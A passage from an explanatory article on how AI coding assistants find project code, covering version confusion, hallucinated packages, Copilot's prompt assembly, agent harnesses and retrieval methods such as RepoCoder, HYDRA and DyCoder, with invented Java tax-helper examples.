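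Most of the versions date from 2021 to 2023, and the researchers chose them so that most of the models would have been trained on data that included them. The models had therefore probably seen the right call but failed to match it to the version in the prompt. When GPT-4.1 received the error messages from a failed test and tried again, its success rate rose from 48.5% to 63.4%. Tests before *GitChameleon 2.0* had found the same weakness. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reviews several of them, including VersiCode, on which GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower than on standard benchmarks.

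The newest models have narrowed the gap but have not closed it. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tracked every public function through 29 versions of the numerical libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They called a function *stable* if its signature stayed the same throughout and *evolving* if a version added, removed or changed it. Without tools or a reasoning step beforehand, models had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, and write out signatures from memory.

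| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

Scores on stable functions hardly changed across library versions, while scores on evolving functions fell towards the latest releases. A description of the missing function, with its name removed, raised accuracy on the fill-in task by 10 to 20 points. Adding the version number to that description did not raise accuracy further, because the number is only useful to a model that already knows what each version contains. When the researchers let three of the models reason before answering on PyTorch, scores rose but the gap between stable and evolving functions remained.

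Cipollone and colleagues could check every wrong answer against the full history of the library. An *invalid* answer names a real function that isn't the one the code needs, an *anachronistic* one exists only in some other version, and an *unknown* one has never existed. When GPT-4.1 filled in calls to evolving PyTorch functions, 20.1% of its answers were invalid, 15.6% unknown and 0.1% anachronistic. For GPT-5.5 the shares were 5.1%, 3.7% and 0.4%. The researchers conclude that models mostly confuse real functions and seldom make them up. That conclusion fits the fill-in task better than the naming task, where the model gets only a description and no surrounding code. On the naming task, GPT-5.1 produced PyTorch names that have never existed 34.2% of the time and real but wrong names 10.0% of the time.

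Mix-ups between versions show up mainly in parameters. When GPT-5.5 wrote signatures from memory for changed PyTorch functions, 6.3% of the parameters belonged to another version, compared with 11.5% for GPT-4.1. Outdated calls can also keep working for a while, which hides the problem. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), one approach scored 74.39% when outdated calls that still worked counted as correct, and 29.27 points lower when they counted as wrong.

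Models also invent whole packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 Python and JavaScript prompts to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked every package name in the 199,840 answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were of packages that didn't exist. The prompts came from a study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024, in which the average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in the new group, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so among top models the gap between open and commercial has closed. But the prompts have been public since January 2025 and may be in the new models' training data, which would make the new rates misleadingly low.

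Smaller models invent packages much more often, and so do models writing in less widely used languages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models and four languages. With a DeepSeek model of 1.3 billion weights, 35.6% of the Python packages did not exist, compared with 12.6% for the 6.7-billion version. In Rust, the larger model lowered the rate only from 49.1% to 44.8%. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, on 2,794 Rust tasks. (A crate is Rust's name for a package.) Rates were similar across makers and sizes, and neither adding relevant documents to the prompt nor asking the model to check its answer reduced them effectively. Public Rust code is scarcer than public Python code, which may be why larger models improve so little in Rust.

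An invented package name is more dangerous than an invented method such as `getTaxRate`, which does no harm beyond a failed build, because anyone can register an unclaimed name on PyPI or on npm, the JavaScript registry. An attacker can find out which names models tend to invent, upload malicious code under one of them and wait for a developer to install it. Churilov found 104 names that all five tested models invented. Within roughly six months, someone had registered a real package under 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1%), and at least one of those packages carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

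## How much of the project do assistants see?

A model receives only its prompt, so whether it can call `TaxRules.rateFor` correctly depends partly on the product it runs in. The helper's code can reach the prompt in several ways, each of which leaves out part of the project: a developer can paste it into a chat window, a plug-in can copy pieces of it from an open file, a search tool can find it in an index of the project, or an agent can open the file itself.

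### Pasted code

A chatbot in a browser sees only what the developer pastes in. Corso and colleagues, for example, gave ChatGPT and Bard a single class for each method.

Pasting suits a developer who already knows which helpers a method needs. A newcomer to the billing team may not know to paste `TaxRules` because they don't know it exists. The pasted copy also doesn't update when a colleague adds a parameter to `rateFor`, so in a long conversation the assistant can write code for an older version of the project.

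Chat panels inside editors save some of the copying. In Microsoft's VS Code editor, a developer can type `#` and a name to attach a file, a folder or selected code, according to VS Code's *Add context to chat*. The panel can also pick up the file the developer has open, as VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents* explains. For `totalFor`, that file would be `Invoice.java`, which the model needs but which doesn't define the helper.

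### What a completion plug-in sends

A completion plug-in makes suggestions while the developer types, so it has to build its prompt automatically and within a fraction of a second. GitHub has described in unusual detail how Copilot did this in 2023.

The first version of Copilot used only the part of the current file before the cursor. By May 2023 it also used the text after the cursor and pieces of other open files, the latter through a technique GitHub (2023) calls "neighboring tabs". Models fast enough for code completion could take in about 6,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 1,500 tokens, a tiny fraction of a typical project.

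Time is just as limited. GitHub's *A developer’s guide to prompt engineering and LLMs* (2023) gives a rule of thumb that each extra 10 milliseconds lowers a suggestion's chance of arriving in time by one percent. The plug-in therefore uses whatever it can get quickly from the editor. It starts with the file's name and language, the text on both sides of the cursor, and up to the 20 most recent tabs.

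It then cuts the other open files into overlapping snippets of up to 60 lines and scores each one by its *Jaccard similarity* to the code near the cursor, which is quick to compute. For two sets $A$ and $B$, this is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

GitHub doesn't define the sets in its guide, but suppose they are the distinct words in each piece of code, ignoring case and punctuation. The comment and signature of `totalFor` contain 14 words. The signature of `rateFor` contains six, of which four also appear in `totalFor` (`static`, `BigDecimal`, `region` and `date`), so it scores 4/16, or 0.25. Now suppose that another tab contains this method:

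```java
// Invented example. File: Quote.java
/** Returns the quote's total, including shipping for its region. */
static BigDecimal totalFor(Quote quote) { ... }
```

Its comment and signature share ten words with those of `totalFor` in `Invoice` and score 10/16, or about 0.63. The plug-in would rank it above the tax helper, though it has nothing to do with tax. Scores for real 60-line snippets would differ, but the measure gives higher scores to code that looks like the code being written, and a method often doesn't look much like the helpers it calls. A similar method does help if it calls the same helper.

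Copilot's models at the time could only continue a single document, so the plug-in inserted the selected snippets as commented-out code, each labeled with its file path. Each candidate piece had a priority, which was highest for the lines directly above the cursor and among the lowest for poorly matching snippets. The plug-in deleted the lowest-priority pieces until the rest fitted, then put the remaining pieces in document order. It had to leave something out in about 95% of cases.

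GitHub reports that neighboring tabs raised developers' acceptance of suggestions by 5% and that using the text after the cursor raised it by 10%. Both are relative increases, so if developers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, a 5% gain would mean one or two more. The figures come from GitHub's own A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product, and GitHub didn't publish the starting rate or the number of developers. They cover all suggestions, not just those that needed code from another file, and developers can accept suggestions that are incorrect.

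The tests also showed that a poor match was better than no match, so GitHub set a very low threshold for including one. The July guide warns that irrelevant text makes a model less accurate. Both can be true if the best available snippet usually has some useful content and the tenth-best usually doesn't.

GitHub's current documentation describes much the same method. The *Application card* for inline suggestions lists the code around the cursor and snippets from open tabs, and mentions "context from the codebase" without explaining what that includes. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* also lists information on the project's structure and file paths. The model might learn from a path that a class called `TaxRules` exists, but not that its method is called `rateFor` or needs a date.

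When there is too much context to include, Copilot gives some priority to files that the current file imports, according to Awesome Copilot's *Understanding Copilot Context*, a guide that covers several Copilot features together. Imports would often lead to the right helper, but a Java class can use another class in the same package (a named group of classes) without importing it. Even when an import is necessary, it may not exist yet, since editors often add it only when the developer first uses the class.

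So it still matters which files are open. Tips in Visual Studio Magazine (2024) recommended keeping one or two relevant tabs open, which assumes the developer knows which ones are relevant.

### Why the plug-ins of 2023 did little better than the chatbots

Copilot and Tabnine ran inside an editor with access to the project's files, but on externally dependent methods their answers failed to compile about as often as ChatGPT's. Corso and colleagues had expected the chatbots to do badly on these methods and were surprised that the plug-ins did too.

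According to GitHub, Copilot's prompt drew on open files, and in May 2023 the company was still experimenting with searching a whole codebase, a feature it was designing for enterprise customers who opted in. Corso and colleagues mention no open file other than the one containing the method's class, so a helper in a closed file probably never reached the model, even though the editor could have looked up any class in the project.

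This explanation is an inference, since the researchers didn't record the prompts or list the open tabs. Tabs left over from earlier methods would rarely have helped, because the 100 methods came from 52 projects. GitHub's posts use VS Code as their example, and the IntelliJ plug-in in the study may have worked differently. Tabnine is harder to explain, since GitHub's posts don't cover it. Corso and colleagues suggest that it beat Bard on these methods because it had access to broader context, but it gave only six correct answers to Bard's two. Rerunning the same methods with each helper's file open would have tested the explanation.

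The tools still got a few methods that depend on external code right. Some of the enclosing classes probably contained other calls to the same helper, which a model could copy. One method needed string operations from other classes, and only ChatGPT solved it. The researchers suggest that it already had information about those classes.

### Tools that index the whole project

With an index, the developer doesn't need to have the right tab open. The tool splits the project into pieces and computes an *embedding* for each one, a list of numbers that is similar for code with similar meaning. It can then search by meaning as well as by exact words. In an example from Microsoft (2025), "fetch user credentials" matches "get authentication token" although the phrases share no words. A search for the tax on an order could find `TaxRules` even if the team had named it `LevyTable`.

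Copilot's chat and agent features work this way. According to Microsoft, Copilot in Visual Studio (a separate product from VS Code) builds a remote index if the project is on GitHub or Microsoft's Azure DevOps hosting service, and a local one otherwise. In spring 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot in VS Code could search by meaning in any workspace, VS Code's term for the folders a developer has open.

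The index covers the project, but the model receives only what a search returns. According to VS Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace*, Copilot "doesn't put the entire workspace into each model request". The results also depend on the available tools and on which files the index excludes. GitHub says Copilot works best when the index is up to date, so a helper written this morning may be harder to find than one written last year.

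The documentation describes these searches for chat and agents, but the card for inline suggestions doesn't mention an index. Copilot's chat and inline suggestions may therefore have access to different parts of the same project, so a developer who gets the right call from chat can't assume that the inline suggestions had the same information.

### Agents that open files themselves

An agent can search for a word, read the results, open a file and search again before it writes anything, so it needs no index. The software that runs this loop and gives the model its tools is called a *harness*. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026 and found that none of them searched code by embeddings. The table compares four of them with Copilot.

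| Tool | How project code reaches the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot inline suggestions | Code around the cursor, snippets from open tabs | GitHub's documentation |
| Copilot chat and agents | Search by meaning, text and file search, files that the developer attaches | Microsoft's and GitHub's documentation |
| Claude Code | Keyword search, shell commands, reading files on demand | Copy of the source code from March 2026 |
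| Codex | Its own file search | Source code, July 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Keyword search, search by file name | Source code, July 2026 |
| Aider | Ranked map of the project's symbols, such as class and method names | Source code, May 2026 |

Aider is the only one of the eleven that gives the model a ranked overview of the project. The overview has a default budget of 1,024 tokens, which grows for large projects. The evidence for Claude Code is weaker than for the others, because Barbaste and colleagues worked from a circulated copy of its source, and the version on sale in July may have differed.

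Barbaste and colleagues suggest that embeddings are missing because code changes too quickly for an index to stay current, and because every coding environment already has fast text search. They didn't test which kind of search works better, and their sample excludes Copilot, which does search by meaning. One of the eleven, OpenClaw, is a general assistant that passes coding work to other agents.

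Keyword search can miss a helper with an unexpected name. An agent that searches for "tax" will find `TaxRules` but might miss `LevyTable` unless "tax" also appears in its code or comments. Searching for a very common word can instead return too many matches. OpenCode, another of the eleven, caps its search results at 100.

An agent that has the tools may still not open the right file. Claude Code's instructions tell the model generally not to propose changes to code it hasn't read. For `totalFor`, the model could comply by reading `Invoice.java` without opening `TaxRules.java`. OpenCode's description of its editing tool says that editing an unread file will cause an error, but Barbaste and colleagues found no such check in OpenCode's source code.

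Most of the systems also load instruction files that the team writes for them, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code and `AGENTS.md` for Codex. Codex joins the files it finds from the project's top folder down to the current one, while Mistral Vibe and OpenCode can add a subfolder's file when the agent reads something in that subfolder. A team could use such a file to record that all tax rates come from `TaxRules`, or that the code rounds only when it charges the customer. That would give the model rules it can't infer from a signature.

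Less is publicly known about Cursor, a popular AI code editor that SpaceX renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that it kept the agent harness that had made it popular, but *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes a rebuilt agent architecture. Because the software is closed-source, outsiders can't check its search as Barbaste and colleagues checked the others. xAI, which SpaceX owns, had already released a different coding agent called Grok Build in May, so Grok Build documentation from before the rename probably describes that agent.

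An agent can also lose code it has already read. The files it opens add to the length of the conversation, and when that gets too long, seven of the eleven systems have a model summarize the conversation and continue from the summary. Claude Code does this when about 13,000 tokens of usable space remain, then restores up to five files. Gemini CLI does it once the conversation fills half of the model's limit, and keeps the most recent 30% word for word. If an agent read `rateFor` early in a long session, the exact parameters may be gone by the time it writes the call, unless the summary included them or the agent opens the file again.

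## How is relevant project code found and put before the model?

A tool that can't fit a whole project into the prompt has to pick parts of it. Most research systems cut the project into pieces, score each piece against the task, and copy the highest-scoring ones into the prompt above the unfinished code. Researchers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. Scoring is the hard step because the ideal search query would be the finished method, which doesn't exist yet. The systems differ mainly in what they search with instead.

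### Cutting the project into pieces

*RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which many later papers use as a baseline, moves a fixed-length window down each file and stores the lines in each window as one piece. For completing a single line or call, the window covers 20 lines and moves 10 at a time, so a 300-line file yields 29 overlapping pieces. For whole function bodies, the window covers 50 lines.

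A window can cut `rateFor` in half, or join the end of one method to the start of an unrelated one. Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language*, avoid this with a *parser*, which reads code according to the grammar of its language and produces a tree with the file at the top, its classes and functions below it, and their statements below those. Their system, HYDRA, stores each function, class and file-level variable whole, and records which files import which.

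One experiment changed only how the code was divided into pieces, keeping the search formula and the model fixed. With whole functions, classes and variables, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 16.7% of DevEval's functions on a first attempt. With chunks of 2,048 tokens that overlapped by half, it solved 8.5%. On RepoExec, a benchmark of 355 Python functions, it scored 20.8% with whole units and 14.0% with chunks. In one failure, a function had to check which paths exist in a file system. The retrieved chunks contained the methods `isdir` and `listdir` but not `exists`, so the model called a nonexistent method, `isfile`, and the code crashed.

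Some of this gain may come from the size of the retrieved pieces. At DevEval's average of about 24 tokens per line, a 2,048-token chunk is about 85 lines long, well over RepoCoder's 20 or 50. Fewer helpers fit in a prompt when they come in long chunks than when they come as short functions.

### Scoring by shared words or by meaning

RepoCoder scores pieces by Jaccard similarity, the measure that Copilot's plug-in used in 2023: shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens in the query and the piece together. Every shared token counts the same, so a match on `static` is worth as much as a match on `tax`. *BM25*, a standard formula in search engines, gives more weight to rare tokens:

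$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times token $t$ occurs in piece $d$, $|d|$ is the length of the piece, and avgdl is the average length. IDF, the *inverse document frequency*, measures how rare a token is. A common version is $\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$, where $N$ is the number of pieces and $n$ the number that contain the token. In a project with 1,000 pieces, of which 600 contain `static` and 5 contain `tax`, a match on `static` has a weight of 0.51 and a match on `tax` a weight of 5.2.

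The constants $k_1$ and $b$ limit the effect of repetition and length. With HYDRA's values of 1.5 and 0.75, a token that occurs five times in a piece of average length counts 1.9 times as much as a token that occurs once. A single match in a piece of twice the average length counts about 30% less than one in a piece of average length.

BM25 and Jaccard both miss a helper named `LevyTable`, which an embedding search can still find. Such a search scores a piece by the cosine of the angle between its list of numbers and the query's:

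$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

In these experiments, searching by embeddings did not consistently work better than searching by shared words. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Jaccard similarity with an embedding model, GPT-3.5-turbo exactly reproduced 49.1% of the developers' calls to project code, compared with 49.2% using Jaccard similarity. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* reports that Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 41.6% of CoderEval's Python functions with embedding search alone and 41.7% with BM25 alone, although the paper chose embeddings because earlier studies had found them better.

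BM25 and embedding search both miss many dependencies. Le-Anh and colleagues measured what share of the dependencies in the developer's own solution each search returned, and found 52% to 57% on both benchmarks. Functions were the easiest to find, at 65% to 76%, and variables, such as constants and settings, were the hardest, at 32% to 38%. Only 8% to 12% of the returned pieces of code were dependencies.

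RepoCoder scores pieces of project code and adds up to ten of them to the prompt as comments, each under its file path. Together they can fill up to half of the prompt. The best match comes last, directly above the unfinished code. Other systems prune the results or first decide whether a search is worthwhile.

### Using a wrong draft as the next query

The lines above the cursor are often a poor guide to the lines that should come next. RepoCoder's answer is to let the model guess, and then to search with the guess:

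1. Search with the last lines of the unfinished code and add the best pieces to the prompt.
2. Have the model write a draft.
3. Build a new query from the last lines of the unfinished code and the first ten lines of the draft.
4. Search again, replace the old pieces with the new ones, and have the model write the code afresh.

The last two steps can repeat. The draft never goes into the prompt, so it can be wrong as long as it contains useful search words.

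In the tax example, to keep the sets small, suppose that the methods in the billing project have no comments and that every name is split at its capital letters. The first query is the signature `static BigDecimal totalFor(Order order)`, which has six distinct tokens: `static`, `big`, `decimal`, `total`, `for` and `order`. Two pieces of the project are candidates for the prompt: the signature of `totalFor` in `Quote`, with six tokens, and the signature of `rateFor` with its class name `TaxRules`, with ten.

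The quote method wins the first search easily, and it has nothing to do with tax. With only that to go on, the model writes this draft:

```java
// Invented example: a wrong draft
BigDecimal rate = TaxService.getTaxRate(order.region());
```

Both names are invented, but the draft adds five tokens to the query, and three of them (`tax`, `rate` and `region`) also occur in the real helper.

| Query | `Quote.totalFor` | `TaxRules.rateFor` |
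|---|---|---|
| Signature only (6 tokens) | 5/7 = 0.71 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Signature and wrong draft (11 tokens) | 5/12 = 0.42 | 7/14 = 0.50 |

The helper now ranks first, and in the second round the model can read that `rateFor` needs a region and a date. The helper's lead is small and depends on details such as comments. If the comments from the earlier versions of these methods stay in, the quote method still leads by 0.53 to 0.42, compared with 0.63 to 0.41 before. The order seldom matters when there is room for ten pieces.

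On real code, the second search helps a little and further searches don't. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 373 function bodies from six small Python projects. It passed all the tests on 23.3% of them with only the current file, 38.3% after one search and 42.6% after two. The third and fourth rounds scored 41.8% and 42.4%. A single search whose query contained the first lines of the developer's own code also scored 42.6%, so for this model a draft was as good a query as the right answer.

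Each round also breaks some code that was correct before. On 1,600 calls to project code, the second round fixed 70 and broke 46. Most of the failures the researchers read came from misleading results, such as a call to a method that takes different parameters in another file.

RepoCoder mostly finds *uses* of a helper. For the calls that GPT-3.5-turbo got right only with retrieved code, about 88% of the retrieved pieces came from files that shared an import with the unfinished file, and 60% came from the same folder. Only 9% came from a file that the unfinished file imports, which is where one would expect a helper's definition. For `totalFor`, the ideal use to retrieve would be a credit-note method that already contains `TaxRules.rateFor(order.region(), order.date())`. The model could copy that call without reading `rateFor`, but it wouldn't learn, for instance, what `rateFor` does with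 an unknown region. If no other code calls the helper yet, there is no call to copy. RepoCoder accordingly helped less on two projects with little repeated code and a lot on the project with the most, although the pattern doesn't hold for every project.

In *A3-CodGen*, Liao, Pan and colleagues (2023) have GPT-3.5-turbo write a single "what-if" draft of the function and a short summary of every function in the project. They search the project's code with the draft and the summaries with the task description, then merge the results. Searching both ways found more reusable functions than searching with the description alone. For each function found, the final prompt includes only the name, signature and summary, which take up far less space than the code. *AlignCoder* (2026) generates several drafts, builds one query from them, and trains its own embedding model to search with that query.

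Generating drafts slows code completion. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a model of 1.3 billion weights, RepoCoder took 4.5 seconds per function, while a single search took 2.2. That is a long wait for a suggestion that should appear while the developer types.

### Looking up real signatures

*De-Hallucinator* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2024) also searches with a draft, but it searches a list of definitions instead of pieces of code, so it can find a helper that nobody has called yet.

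One system first writes an entry for every function, class and attribute in the project. A function's entry gives its full name, its parameters with any types and default values, and its description if it has one. Writing these entries takes under a second per 1,000 lines of Python. The model then drafts the code, and an embedding model finds the entries closest to each line of the draft. The system merges the results, puts the 20 best entries at the top of the prompt as comments, and asks for the code again, up to three times.

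In the paper's running example, a function has to return the documents most relevant to a keyword. The model sorted them by `x.score`, an attribute that doesn't exist. A search with the unfinished code returned only `find_by_keyword`, which the function already used. A search with the wrong draft returned the helper that the model needed:

```python
relevance(document: str, keyword: str) -> float
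```

The next attempt called `relevance(keyword, doc)`. The paper marks this call as correct, but the arguments are in the opposite order from the signature. Python would accept them, but the ranking could be nonsense. This is probably a slip in the illustration, though models also make this mistake with signatures they have read.

The lookup often fails. Eghbali and Pradel inspected 20 tasks for each of four models, the largest with 15.5 billion weights. Each set of 20 tasks contained 22 to 25 calls to project code, and the right entry reached the prompt for three to six of them. Searching with the unfinished code alone found the right entry for two to five calls, so using the model's draft added about one per model. Most misses happened because the draft had little in common with the real code. Stronger models should write more useful drafts. In the RepoCoder experiments, the second search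 found a call to the right method for 90% of the eligible tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo and for 81% with a model of 350 million weights.

A signature also leaves out some information. For example, `static BigDecimal rateFor(Region region, LocalDate date)` doesn't show whether a rate of 20% is returned as 0.2 or 20. The method's body or an example of its use would show which, but either takes more space.

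### Following dependencies

Resemblance is only an indirect sign that a method will need a piece of code. A more direct approach is to work out what the method will call. This is simple for a finished method, because a parser can list its calls, and the imports and types show which code each call refers to. An unfinished method has no body, so a program has to infer its likely calls from the types in its signature, the imports at the top of its file, and the calls in neighbouring methods.

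The signature of `totalFor` mentions `Order`, which leads the program to the `Order` class and its methods `region()`, `date()` and `subtotal()`, all of which the model needs. If another method in `Invoice` already calls `TaxRules.rateFor`, the program can follow that call to the helper. But if `totalFor` is the first method in `Invoice` to deal with tax, nothing in the file refers to `TaxRules`, and no rule of this kind will find it.

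HYDRA collects everything in the current file and in the files that it imports. A small neural network then estimates, separately for each candidate, the probability that the new function will use it. Le-Anh and colleagues trained this network on about 565,000 examples from 2,864 Python projects. They first tried to train embeddings that place a function near its dependencies, but the training did not converge, because two helpers needed by one function may not both be needed by another. HYDRA keeps every candidate with a probability above 0.25. This threshold is set low because a missing helper does more harm than a superfluous one.

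HYDRA's network found 92% of the dependencies on RepoExec and 89% on DevEval, but 84% to 89% of what it kept was unnecessary. HYDRA also adds the five best BM25 matches, because a dependency's definition doesn't show how the project uses it. For example, when the task was to write `snake_case_to_camel`, the network found the dependencies, and BM25 found the sister function `camel_case_to_snake`, which uses them.

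The 92% and 89% are probably too optimistic for new code. Benchmark tasks come from finished software, so the file may still contain imports the developer added for the function the model has to write. Eghbali and Pradel deleted such imports from their test files for this reason. A developer writing a new method often hasn't added the import yet.

Better retrieval also raised scores very little. On DevEval, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 16.7% of functions with BM25 alone, 16.8% with the dependency network and 17.3% with both. So the model failed on most functions even when nearly all the needed code was in the prompt.

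### Mapping the whole project or only a part

A *dependency graph* extends the same idea to the whole project. Its points are functions, classes and files, and its links are the calls, imports and inheritance relations between them. *RepoScope* (2025) builds such a graph, starts from whatever the unfinished function's file imports, and follows the links to predict chains of calls that the function might set off. It then combines these chains with similar code and other information in a four-part prompt. Two other systems, DRACO and GraphCoder, track how data and control pass between individual statements. They were built to complete single lines, and they did poorly when *In Line with Context* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied them to whole function bodies.

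Building a full graph of a project with more than 100,000 lines can take hours, and every edit can make part of it outdated. Fixed rules for following the links can also miss relevant code. The paper on partial graphs gives the example of `iteratepath`, a Python function that splits a file path into its parts and needs a helper called `normpath`. RepoScope missed `normpath` because its rules start from imports and the helper is in the same file. *AlignCoder* missed it too, because it returned only the five best matches by embedding similarity to the task. The lowest of those scored 0.792, while `normpath` scored 0.592.

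That paper's own system, DyCoder, has a language model explore the project a few functions at a time, much as an agent would. It works as follows:

1. The model receives the task's signature and a list of the project's folders and files, and names the files that look relevant. DyCoder always adds the file that contains the task.
2. A parser lists the functions in those files, and the model picks a few as starting points.
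3. The model chooses one of these functions to read. From its code and its file's imports, the model lists the functions that it calls. DyCoder looks up each name in the project, discards any that it can't find, and adds the rest to the candidates. This step repeats up to ten times.
4. The model picks the five most useful functions among those it has read.
5. DyCoder adds the ten functions whose embeddings are closest to the signature, removes duplicates, and asks for the code.

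It then throws the partial graph away, so it doesn't have to keep one up to date. DyCoder did find `normpath`, which similar functions such as `parts` call. The lookup in the third step matters because a language model can invent links as easily as it invents calls. In a manual check of 60 of these steps, the list of calls was completely right in about 93%.

They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These are first-attempt scores for Qwen3-Coder-30B:

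| Version of DyCoder | CoderEval (Python) | DevEval |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| Without similar functions | 42.9% | 35.7% |
| Without following calls (starting points only) | 46.5% | 42.4% |
| Without any exploration (similar functions only) | 41.6% | 22.9% |

Similar functions and functions found by exploration complement each other. Following the call graph accounts for the smaller share of the gain from exploration. On DevEval, starting points that the model chose from lists of file and function names added 19.5 points, and following calls from there added another 4.5.

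This reliance on names is also a weakness. `TaxRules.java` is easy to pick for a billing task, but if `rateFor` were in `Util.java`, the model might never open that file unless a function it read along the way called `rateFor`. Files with such general names can be common in mature projects, as the earlier count of "util" files showed.

DyCoder took 148 seconds per function and RepoScope took 1,096, which the paper reports as a 7.4-fold speed-up. Those times include preparing the project from scratch. If each tool prepared the project once and reused the result, DyCoder would take about 62 seconds and RepoScope about 221, a speed-up closer to 3.5, before counting the time to repair RepoScope's graph after each edit. Even 62 seconds is too slow for suggestions during typing. DyCoder also used 13,100 tokens per function on CoderEval against RepoScope's 5,100, at a cost of about 0.4 cents.

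Nearly all of these tests used Python. The DyCoder researchers expect dependencies to be easier to identify in languages such as Java, where the code states the type of every parameter. Yang and colleagues' benchmark has tasks in five languages, so they can compare gains across languages.

### Showing the model where its code will be used

A new method's dependencies show a model what it can call, and the code that calls the method can show what the result should look like. Hu and colleagues use both in a system called InlineCoder. It has the model write a draft, finds every place in the project that calls the unfinished method, and copies the draft's body into the calling code, a step programmers call *inlining*.

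Suppose that the billing project's checkout contains these lines:

```java
// Invented example. File: Checkout.java
BigDecimal due = Invoice.totalFor(basket);
card.charge(due.setScale(2, RoundingMode.HALF_UP));
```

InlineCoder replaces the parameter `order` with the caller's variable `basket`, turns `return` into an assignment to `result`, and passes `result` on to `due`:

```java
// The same lines with the wrong draft inlined
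BigDecimal rate = TaxService.getTaxRate(basket.region());
BigDecimal tax = basket.subtotal().multiply(rate);
BigDecimal result = basket.subtotal().add(tax);
BigDecimal due = result;
card.charge(due.setScale(2, RoundingMode.HALF_UP));
```

The prompt now shows that the checkout rounds to whole cents just before it charges the card, so `totalFor` shouldn't round. None of the searches for helpers would reliably find that rule.

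The draft still contains the invented call, which InlineCoder handles separately. It collects the names of the functions that the draft calls, adds others that the model expects to need, and retrieves every project function whose name contains one of them. A draft that calls `rate` would lead InlineCoder to `rateFor`, but one that calls `getTaxRate` would not, because `rateFor` doesn't contain that name. De-Hallucinator compares by meaning, so it would have a better chance of finding `rateFor` in the second case.

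The final prompt also tells the model how far to trust its draft. InlineCoder calculates the draft's *perplexity*, which is based on the probability $p_j$ that a small language model gives to each of its $M$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log p_j\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 100%, and 2 means that its average uncertainty matched a choice between two equally likely tokens. The prompt describes a draft as good if its perplexity is below 1.3, advises the model to use part of it between 1.3 and 2, and suggests starting again above 2. Because perplexity is an average, it can hide a single bad name. A draft with 39 tokens at 99% probability and one at 31%, the level of uncertainty behind `isReacting`, has a perplexity of 1.04, so the prompt would describe it as good.

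Hu and colleagues tested InlineCoder with DeepSeek-V3 on DevEval. They scored the answers by *BLEU*, which measures how many short sequences of tokens an answer shares with the developer's version. They didn't run the tests, because pass rates varied between runs for reasons unrelated to the models. The complete system scored 57.1, compared with 52.4 when the prompt showed the callers without inlining the draft and 51.3 without any callers, so a plain list of callers helped little. The largest drop, to 44.2, came from leaving the draft out of the final prompt. Callers should help most with a function's return value, but the gain there was small. InlineCoder reproduced the developer's last line exactly in 37.9% of cases, against 35.4% for a basic prompt.

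These results are hard to apply to new code for two reasons. The benchmarks supply the code of each function's dependencies, and both the basic prompt and InlineCoder's first prompt included it, so the experiment doesn't show whether InlineCoder could find `TaxRules` by itself. The functions also had callers only because developers had already finished them, whereas a developer who writes `totalFor` before the checkout code has no callers to inline.

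### Searching while the model writes

The systems described so far all finish searching before the model starts its final answer. But different lines may need different helpers, and one wrong token can cause errors in the code after it, as with `isReacting`. Duan and colleagues therefore built ACTOR, which searches again at the points where the model is most likely to make a mistake.

They call these points *critical tokens* and identify them in training by any one of three signs: the model's first choice differs from the developer's token, its probabilities are spread over many options, or the tokens that follow depend heavily on this one. By this definition, 5% to 11% of tokens are critical, depending on the model. Not all of them are names of helpers. In one task, which required removing the oldest item from a cache, the model wrote `self` where the developer had written `next`, and the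 rest of the function took the wrong approach.

As the model writes code, ACTOR uses several small classifiers to check each token based on the model's internal state. If all of them classify the token as critical, ACTOR builds a query from the task, the code so far and the token itself. It searches the project, puts the new results in the prompt, and has the model choose that token again. The new results stay in the prompt until the next critical token. In `totalFor`, the model might have written `BigDecimal rate = Tax` and be about to add `Service`. If the classifiers flag `Service`, the new search could return `TaxRules`, and the model could choose a different token.

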